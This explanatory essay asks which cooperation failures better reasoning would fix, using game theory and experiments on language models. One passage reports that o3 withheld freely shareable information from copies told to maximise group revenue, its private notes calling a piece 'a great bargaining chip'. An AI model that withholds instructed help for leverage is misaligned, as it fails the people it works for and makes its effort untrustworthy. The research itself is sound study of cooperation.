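# Which Cooperation Problems General Capability Would Solve and Which It Would Not

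## What kinds of cooperation problem are there, and what could capability change?

In a cooperation problem, several parties end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. For example, fishing crews might empty the lake they all depend on, or two drivers might collide in an intersection. The parties can be people, firms, governments or AI systems, and the stakes range from a missed meeting to a war.

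Some of these failures look like mistakes in thinking that cleverer parties would avoid, but others seem to affect clever parties just as easily. How many would disappear if the parties had more general capability, meaning that they were better at reasoning, forecasting, planning and carrying out their plans, whatever their goals?

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, called for a research field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe cooperative AI as an emerging subfield. The most hopeful view of what capability could change is what Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", that sufficiently advanced AI systems (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Clifton,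 Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider a reason to doubt this, which is that systems capable enough to start a conflict that hurts all of them may still not be capable enough to avoid it. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to ease as general capabilities improve, but warn that conflicts of interest may get worse.

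### Three small games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that record how much each player likes each outcome. A higher number means only that the player prefers that outcome. The preference need not be for money or anything selfish. For example, an aid worker's payoffs might count meals that reach strangers.

Two workers are in separate rooms, each with a left and a right lever. A machine starts if both pull the lever on the same side, and otherwise nothing happens. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

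| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both workers rank the outcomes the same way, so this is a common-interest game. If neither worker chooses at random, the game has two Nash equilibria: both pull left, or both pull right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Here, a worker who switches sides alone drops from 1 to 0. Moving from a mismatch to a match is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

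Two workers who both know this table can still make mismatched choices, because nothing in it favours left over right. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, or which equilibrium to play when a game has several. The workers could solve it by talking to each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that when preferences coincide, one agent can announce a move and the others can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

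Cooperation fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for another reason. The usual story is about two suspects tempted to testify against each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a simpler one. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it, and both would rather have two caps than one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each gets 2. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has both caps, worth 3, and Rose has nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs to test AI models, with "cooperate" for handing over and "defect" for keeping.

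| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Rose defects, Bill gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Bill either way, and the same holds for Rose, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Predicting Rose's move more accurately would therefore not change what Bill does.

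In Chicken, forecasts matter a great deal. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. These are the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give, doubled to make whole numbers:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other will do. That gives two equilibria with one driver swerving in each, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists a third, in which the players randomise independently. With the payoffs above, each driver goes straight half the time. Against such an opponent, swerving and going straight both yield 1.5 on average, so neither driver can do better by changing. They crash in one run out of four, even though neither has made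 a mistake. Talk also helps less than it did with the levers, because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard it or not to believe it.

Only the crash counts as a cooperation problem here. When one driver swerves alone, no other outcome is better for both, even if the one who swerved resents the result. The definition therefore covers waste but not unfairness. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the same standard to conflict, which it treats as costly when everyone involved prefers some other outcome to the one that occurs.

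Pure conflict, where any gain to one side is a loss to the other, also falls outside the definition. It is rarer than the prominence of chess and poker in AI research might suggest. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues find some common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

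### Capability and disposition

An agent may fail to cooperate because it cannot work out how, or because it can but does something else. The second kind of failure depends on the agent's disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has several options, such as helping or withholding help. Disposition is distinct from ability. For example, a negotiator who reads people well can use that skill to settle a dispute or to pressure the other side.

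Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to measure the two separately. They ran ten copies of one language model for 20 rounds and spread 100 pieces of information among them. Every task needed four pieces, and a copy could ask the others for whatever it lacked. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept it too. The researchers told all the copies to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of what a simple policy of asking, answering and submitting would have produced, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

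The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully and o3 only had to ask for pieces and submit finished tasks, it reached 95% of the ceiling. When software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, it reached 15%, because it was not passing on the information even though it could do the work.

The experiment covered eight models, all from 2025, which is too few to show how capability and cooperation are related in general. The split between the two tests is also imperfect, because the version in which software makes the requests may partly measure how a model copes with a different flow of requests. o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version but reached only 17% of the ceiling when software made them. Still, a gap of about 80 points within one model is hard to explain by a general lack of skill,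 and Yadav and colleagues also found that a small bonus for sharing raised cooperation in the models that had been holding back.

More intelligence might not have closed the gap, because the scoring left each sender exactly as well off whether it helped or not. An agent that wanted to raise the group's revenue and reasoned well would have sent the pieces, but one that cared only about its own score had no reason to send or withhold them, and better reasoning would not have given it one.

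### Playing a game better and changing it

Even when capability does help, it can do so in two different ways. In a 2020 talk to AI researchers, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished the problem of reaching a good outcome under given preferences and constraints from the problem of redesigning those constraints or preferences so that agents make better choices. Economists call the first equilibrium selection and the second mechanism design.

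A Chicken player who correctly predicts that the other driver will go straight, and swerves, is playing a fixed game better. Bill and Rose have little room to play theirs better, but they might change it. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who takes the other's cap and keeps their own must pay the other 2. A lone cooperator now ends up with 2 instead of 0, and a lone defector with 1 instead of 3. Although neither has become any kinder, each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

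The contract is a cooperation mechanism, an arrangement that makes cooperation worthwhile for the players without changing what they value. Tewolde and colleagues add two conditions for the mechanisms they study: players must remain free to act as they could in the original game, and the mechanism must not add payoff from outside. The cap contract meets both, since it only moves payoff from one player to the other. It also requires someone who can verify who kept a cap and collect the payment. Changing a game generally means building some way to verify actions, communicate or make binding commitments.

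Repetition also changes a game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, whose equilibrium concept the experiment called into question, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. Unlike a single round, a hundred linked rounds let a player reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

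Fearon finds it fairly clear how AI could help people do better within a given game, but less clear how it could help design one. According to Dafoe and colleagues, he also conjectures that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of problem.

### A test in two steps

The distinction suggests sorting cooperation problems by two questions. The first is whether the failure would remain if the parties' reasoning improved without limit but their values and institutions stayed fixed, where "institutions" covers every rule, channel of communication and means of enforcement they already have. The second is whether it would remain if they could also use their abilities to build new institutions. On the standard analysis, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fail to cooperate in the first case, because flawless reasoners defect. Whether they fail in the second depends on whether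 they can create and enforce something like the cap contract.

Values have to stay fixed or the test becomes too easy. If Bill and Rose each came to care about the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each of them, one-sided cooperation 3 and mutual defection 2. The dilemma would be gone, but only because their preferences had changed. Dafoe and colleagues likewise say that cooperative AI takes agents' fundamental preferences as given, while the separate field of AI alignment deals with making a machine's preferences match what its owner intends.

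A perfect reasoner draws every inference its evidence allows, but it may still lack a fact that someone else is hiding.

Decision theorists disagree about what perfect reasoning recommends. Some hold that a player who faces a near-copy of itself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents may often meet opponents very similar to themselves, so the dispute matters in practice. The second step also has a timing problem, since a problem that enough capability would solve could still do damage before then. Clifton points out that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another's workings or design successors that others can trust.

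Cooperation problems range from those where the parties share aims to those where their aims clash. At one end, everyone wants the same outcome and the parties only have to find it together. In social dilemmas, they can all see the better outcome, but each gains by leaving the effort to others. Private information is something one party knows about its own strength, resolve or what it stands to lose that the others don't, and it can lead the parties to miss a deal they would all have preferred to a fight. In a commitment problem, the parties can see the deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it from doing so. Incompatible commitments are binding positions that parties adopt separately and that cannot all hold, as when both drivers in Chicken throw away their steering wheels. At the far end, the parties' terminal values, the things they want for their own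 sake, clash. There may then be no outcome that everyone prefers to fighting and so, strictly speaking, no cooperation problem left to solve. Any of these problems can become more complicated if the parties act through delegates or if one of them is far stronger than the rest.

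## When everyone wants the same outcome, is good reasoning enough?

The two workers at their levers could fail even though they wanted the same thing. A shared aim makes a problem easy only when something singles out one solution for everybody.

### The lever that pays less

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. They share no labels for the levers, so neither can choose "lever one" and expect the other to know which lever that is. They can only pick at random, which gives them a one in ten chance of matching.

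Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. A player who goes for the highest score has nine levers to choose from and has a 1/9 chance of matching a partner who does the same, for an average of 0.11 points. But there is only one 0.9 lever, so two players who both choose it score 0.9 every time. Lowering the value of one lever therefore raises the expected score of two sensible strangers from 0.1 to 0.9.

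Self-play, a common way of training AI agents, misses this. An agent practises with copies of itself, and because the copies learn together, they can settle on any of the nine better levers and score the full point. Agents from separate training runs tend to settle on different levers, so they failed to coordinate when Hu and colleagues paired them up.

Their alternative, other-play, stops the agent from relying on arbitrary labels. During practice, the program shuffles everything that can be swapped without changing the payoffs, separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever four" then matches its partner only one time in nine, because the partner's lever four could be any of the nine equal ones. The 0.9 lever can't be swapped with any other, so two agents that both choose it always match. If J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, and φ is a random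 relabelling, self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂) and other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Hu and colleagues argued that designers who couldn't agree on labels could do no better than other-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in this argument, which assumes that other-play has only one best answer. In their counterexample, two players choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. They have an even chance of matching in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan is worth 0.5 on average, because half the time the players are sure to earn a point in the second round, and the rest averages out to zero. If one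 player repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5.

Other-play rates the two plans equally, so agents trained separately may learn different ones. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method is optimal. However, the designers have to agree on that rule beforehand, and the aim was to coordinate without prior agreement. A perfect reasoner working from the payoffs alone would learn only that the plans are tied. Choosing to repeat what worked because it seems more natural than switching relies on a shared sense of what is natural, which isn't in the payoffs.

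### The Stag Hunt

In other games one solution clearly beats the rest, and good reasoners can still miss it. Two hunters separately decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 48, 48 | 0, 25 |
| Hare | 25, 0 | 25, 25 |

Both hunters would most like to hunt stag together. (This isn't strictly a common-interest game, since they disagree about who should go hungry if only one of them hunts stag.) Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If p is the chance that the other hunter hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 48p on average and hunting hare is worth 25. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 25/48, or about 52%. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should hunt hare.

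Each hunter's confidence depends on what the other expects, which depends on what the first expects. Two hunters who both expect stag will be right, and so will two who both expect hare. Learning that the other hunter is perfectly rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational hunter could choose either. Better forecasting helps if the hunters have evidence to forecast from, such as earlier hunts, but strangers may not have any.

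The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests AI models on a version that pays a hunter 4 when both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 when both hunt hare. With these payoffs, a hunter needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hunt stag to justify doing the same. In a riskier version, with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 3, the hunter needs to be at least three-quarters confident.

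The payoffs also affect how far a promise can be trusted. In the first table, a hunter who says "I'll hunt stag" has no reason to lie, because someone who secretly planned to hunt hare would get 25 whatever the listener did. With the 4, 0, 3, 2 payoffs, a hare hunter does better if the listener hunts stag, so the speaker would want the promise to be believed whether or not it was true.

### Focal points, conventions and second chances

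People often coordinate even when no option has a better payoff. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point, which people converge on because it stands out, not because it has a higher payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100.

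To find a focal point, a player needs to know what stands out to the other player. A commuter who arrives by train might think of Grand Central, while a tourist might think of the Empire State Building, and neither would be reasoning badly.

A convention saves people from having to guess what others will do. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed conventions as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them. Driving on the right is an example, though driving on the left would have worked as well. Once a convention exists, it is a fact that a capable newcomer can learn by watching others.

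Talking would have solved the two workers' problem, but it works only if the players share a language and know who should speak. If they speak at once, they may propose different things. A similar problem arises when each waits for the other to go first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a video of two self-driving Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works well with human drivers, who will go first, but two cars that both wait get stuck.

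If the players meet more than once, they can learn from a failed attempt. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in 1990 how players without common labels can use the history of play to coordinate. Suppose there are three identical levers and the two players pull different ones. Only one lever is untouched, so they can both pull it in the next round and match for certain. With ten levers, eight remain untouched and none of them stands out. But each player can choose at random between the two levers already pulled, which gives them an even chance of matching each round. After five such rounds, the chance that they still haven't matched is about 3%. Once they match, they can both keep pulling that lever.

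Repetition doesn't entirely remove Treutlein and colleagues' problem, because the players still have to think of the same plan. But a wrong guess does little harm when each player can see what the other did and adjust. Coordination is harder when the players prefer different equilibria, as in Chicken, because each then has a reason to wait for the other to give way.

### Silent coordination by language models

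Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version the models picked an answer, in another they guessed what a partner would pick, and in a third they tried to match a partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1.

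People in Amsterdam scored 1.12 for agreement when they just picked and 1.85 when they tried to match. Three Llama models, pooled, scored 2.02 and 2.24. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but trying to match raised their score much less. That suggests that most of their agreement came from similar habits rather than from working out what a partner would do.

When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but worse than people in Nottingham. Asked to match on Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario, most people chose Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always picked Ontario, the only one in Canada. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979,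 1980, 1981 and 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which would help two mathematicians match, but people leaned towards 2000.

Aharon and colleagues tested whether models coordinate better when they think for longer, using OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. More effort brought no clear improvement and sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. When asked to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose the year 1978 on its highest setting, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

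Results from two 2025 models don't establish that reasoning never helps. But the same request to think like a local raised the models' overall agreement to the human level or above, so they could evidently use information about what stands out to people in Nottingham once prompted to look for it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that a model's size did not predict how well its copies coordinated without talking. The copies did well in most two-player games, especially those that only required matching, but were much less reliable in teams.

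Hayler and colleagues used a game with a safe option, similar to the 0.9 lever. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees them 5 points overall. Removing the wall is the best choice for strangers who can't count on a shared code.

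Several of the leading models from late 2025 used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary, then concluded that "on" naturally meant cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 concluded that it naturally meant dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It acted as if the copies were bound to share a code, but they did not reliably share one.

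More reasoning had mixed effects here too. Higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinate less well, because their reasoning more often assumed a shared code that did not exist. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped more reliably. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points without it and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5, but both scored 5 every time with it.

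Repetition helped about as much as Crawford and Haller's analysis would suggest. In one ten-round version, the signals were scrambled in a way the players couldn't see, so they could build a code only by trial and error. The safe option, revealing the answer in every round, would have earned them 50 points. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77. The instruction that had helped in a single round lowered scores to about 50 here, because it led the models to keep to the safe option.

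Another approach is for agents to reason from the scene in front of them all instead of trying to predict one another. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting at the same moment often fail both to split up targets and to converge on one. They did better with this approach than with prediction.

### When helping is free

In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing experiment, a public directory listed who held each piece of information, and the agents could send as many messages as they liked. Each agent had two tasks open at a time. Software that followed a three-step policy of asking, answering and submitting finished 204 tasks on average, while ten copies of o3 finished 34 and ten copies of o3-mini finished 103.

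The table shows how four of the eight models did on their own and when software took over one side of the exchange, as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling.

| Model | On its own | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when every request got a truthful answer, so its main problem, unlike o3's, was a lack of skill. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.16) between performance and general capability, which they measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers.

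The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these for talk of withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found it in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may justify a choice after the fact instead of causing it, but these match what o3 did. The evidence for unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini, because only 0.1% of its notes contained such talk. Its poor result when software made the requests may have had another cause.

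In one sense, o3's failure was a mistake in reasoning, because haggling over something it could give away at no loss is a poor way to raise the group's revenue. Spelling out the three-step policy raised o3's output by 83%, which suggests that it had partly misjudged what the instruction to cooperate required. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised output by 191%. The bonus gave each copy its own reason to share but no new information about how to do the work, so the size of the effect suggests that disposition was a large part of the problem. Even with the bonus, o3 finished only 100 tasks, less than half of the ceiling.

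*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents with separate goals often did each other favours without any incentive, so withholding help is not a general trait of language models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in long open-world tasks with communication and found that skill at working alone does not guarantee skill at working together.

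### What the late-2026 models can do

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that could play a cooperative game with programs it had never seen. Every run began in a fresh workspace, where the model could test its program only with a partner it had written itself. The researchers then paired programs from different runs.

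One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. In one kitchen, the players have to establish a convention as they go. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with strangers. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. In a version of the card game Yokai, programs written by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.9 and 6.5 points with strangers, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small earlier sample.

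These results are far better than those in Hayler and colleagues' games, only partly because the models were more capable. Chirra and colleagues' models could also test and revise their programs, and the results suggest they needed to do so to succeed consistently. The programs could also adapt to their partners' behavior during a game, which Alice and Bob could not do in a single round.

The models may also share focal points because they learned from similar text. Memorization of the benchmark is a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens and the models also did well in two new kitchens the researchers designed.

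The card game Hanabi shows how much a known convention helps. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and must share information through a limited number of hints. Chirra and colleagues paired the models' programs with a bot that follows the conventions of a community of human players. Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with it. After the model read a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. When the models' programs played with unfamiliar partners and had no written convention, they still scored well below the best specially trained Hanabi agents.

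In all these games the players share a single score, so none of them has to decide, as o3 did, whether to help when only someone else gains. The researchers gave the models different goals, though. The more capable models wrote programs that worked together better when asked for programs that would work with strangers. They also did better when asked to score as high as possible with their own partner programs, but their programs then lost more points when paired with strangers.

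## Do better reasoners cooperate more in social dilemmas?

Players who share a single score have no reason to exploit each other. In a social dilemma, each player has its own score and can raise it at the others' expense, so better reasoning could make a player better at either cooperating or free riding. Which of these happens depends a lot on how long the players expect to interact and whether they know when the interaction will end.

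### Working back from the last round

With one round to play, better reasoning doesn't help Bill and Rose. If they care only about caps, both keep their own, and each ends up with 1 cap instead of 2.

Larger groups face the same problem in a public goods game. Each of N players starts with e points and puts some of them, c, into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor α and the players share it equally, so player i ends up with

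πᵢ = e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

If four players equally split a pot that doubles, a player who puts in one point gets half a point back, and the other three each receive half a point. The group gains a point, but the contributor loses half a point.

Suppose Bill and Rose face their choice ten times and know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the ninth round can't change that, so they may as well defect then too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a game in which one player at a time can give up some of their own payoff to help another. Nobody ever helps if everyone knows which round is last.

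The centipede game makes the waste easier to see. Rose and Bill take turns, and whoever's turn it is can take the larger share and end the game, or pass. These are the payoffs in one version:

| Game ends when | Rose gets | Bill gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rose takes on turn 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bill takes on turn 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Rose takes on turn 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Bill takes on turn 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

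On turn 4 Bill would take, because he prefers 32 to 16. Rose expects this and would take on turn 3, which gives Bill a reason to take on turn 2. Rose therefore takes 4 on the first turn and leaves Bill with 1, although both would have done far better by passing to the end.

Cooperation can unravel like this even in a single round. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has lost two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveller to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both the lower claim, but adds $2 for whoever made it and subtracts $2 from the other. If both claim $100, each gets $100. But either could get $101 by claiming $99 instead. If the other expects that, they do better by claiming $98, and the same reasoning leads both down to $2.

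Few people follow these arguments to the end. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known last round, people usually cooperate less as the end approaches, yet 10–20% still cooperate in the final round. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that people with more practice at backward induction, such as chess players, came closer to the theoretical prediction in the centipede game. Steven Levitt and colleagues later found that chess players almost never did what the theory predicts.

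A player who passes may be reasoning well. Backward induction requires Rose to be sure that Bill will reason this way at every later point, and that he is equally sure about her. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt can support cooperation for much of a long game. If Bill thinks there is a slight chance that Rose simply reciprocates cooperation, he can do better by cooperating until near the end, and Rose benefits from keeping him thinking so. Two players who knew exactly how the other reasoned would lose that benefit.

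*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers an alternative to backward induction. It considers a player whose plan is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, and who follows that plan with the same probability at every point in the game. Full cooperation is then stable if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

where H is the number of rounds, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting alone. Bill and Rose would need only three rounds. The result depends on the assumption that a player can't keep to the plan for nine rounds and drop it in the tenth. Someone who is free to choose round by round still gains by defecting at the end.

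### When nobody knows which round is the last

If there is always some chance of another round, players can't use backward induction, because no round is certain to be the last. A player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, and whether defecting still benefits the player depends on the payoffs and on how likely another round is.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) ran an experiment with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability. A game lasts four rounds on average when this probability is 0.75 and two rounds when it is 0.5.

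Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. Two players who both follow the second plan earn 48 in every round. If only one of them does, the defector gains 50 against 12 in the first round, and both get 25 in every round after that. These are a player's expected totals:

| Player's plan | Partner's plan | Total at 0.75 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
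| Cooperate until betrayed | Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 96 |
| Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect | 87 | 37 |
| Always defect | Cooperate until betrayed | 125 | 75 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 100 | 50 |

Let p be the chance that the partner will cooperate until betrayed. At a continuation probability of 0.75, cooperating until betrayed is the better plan if 192p + 87(1 − p) > 125p + 100(1 − p), which means p must be above 13/80, or about 0.16. At a continuation probability of 0.5, p must be above 13/34, or about 0.38.

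Repetition has turned the dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players cooperate until betrayed and another in which both always defect. Results known as folk theorems show that repeated games usually have many equilibria if the future matters enough. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.08, which is true in both versions of the experiment. A perfect reasoner would know that but would still have to judge what its partner was likely to do. When the chance of another round is 0.5, it would need to be more than twice as confident in its partner's cooperation as in the other version before cooperating itself.

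### Students sorted by test score

Proto and colleagues recruited 792 people across all their treatments, mostly students at a British university with no training in game theory. In the main treatments, participants took an intelligence test based on abstract patterns and came back on another day to play. The researchers put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others without telling participants why. Each participant played one repeated game after another for about 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each game.

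When the chance of another round was 0.75, both groups at first cooperated about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed near 40% in the low-scoring group. Greater kindness among the high scorers does not explain the difference, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

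High and low scorers differed in how consistently they stuck to a profitable plan. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect. Defecting gained them 2 extra points immediately but put at risk the 23 extra points that each later round of mutual cooperation was worth. High scorers punished partners who defected as much as low scorers did, and if anything slightly more.

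Proto and colleagues also estimated how much each plan would have earned against the other players in the group. They compared the groups after similar numbers of rounds, because high scorers played faster and got more practice. In the low-scoring group, always defecting earned about 30 points per round, while cooperating until betrayed or a similar conditional plan would have earned about 37. Yet 43% of the plans low scorers chose were to always defect, so many of them were acting against their own self-interest. In the high-scoring group, the conditional plans earned about 42, because more of the other players were also using them. Players therefore gained more from reasoning well when the others in their group also reasoned well.

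At a continuation probability of 0.5, the high-scoring group's advantage largely disappeared, and cooperation was low in both groups except in one unusual high-scoring session, where it rose. This makes it hard to argue that intelligence produces a general preference for cooperation, because the high scorers mostly cooperated only when a modest amount of trust was enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

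The researchers also ran the Stag Hunt described earlier as a repeated game. Both groups soon settled on hunting stag and had little reason to stop, since a player who abandons a successful hunt loses points immediately. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make matching choices but prefer different ones, so each match gives one player 48 and the other 25. Both groups matched about equally often, but high scorers were better at taking turns, which shared the gains more evenly. High scorers also did better in a fourth game, which offered a compromise that either player could exploit for a quick gain. Intelligence seems to have mattered most when a player had to pass up an immediate gain to protect a larger one later.

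Personality had a different effect. When players were sorted by agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable group initially cooperated about ten percentage points more often. The gap then shrank as the less agreeable players learned that cooperating benefited them. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious about being exploited.

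The participants had all signed up for a paid experiment, and nearly all were university students, so the range of ability was narrow. Test scores may also correlate with habits the researchers didn't measure. The results still fit the theory closely, because the same difference in ability had a large effect in one version of a game and almost none in another that differed only in the chance of another round.

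Greater intelligence doesn't always lead people to the self-interested choice. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) in which one person could send money to another, who could then send some back. A purely self-interested second player would keep everything, so a self-interested first player would send nothing. People with higher IQ scores sent more. As second players, they returned more to those who had been generous and less to those who hadn't.

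### Language models with one round to play

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had language models play one round of each of several games. Their Prisoner's Dilemma used Bill and Rose's payoffs multiplied by 100, and their public goods game had four players and a pot that doubled. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

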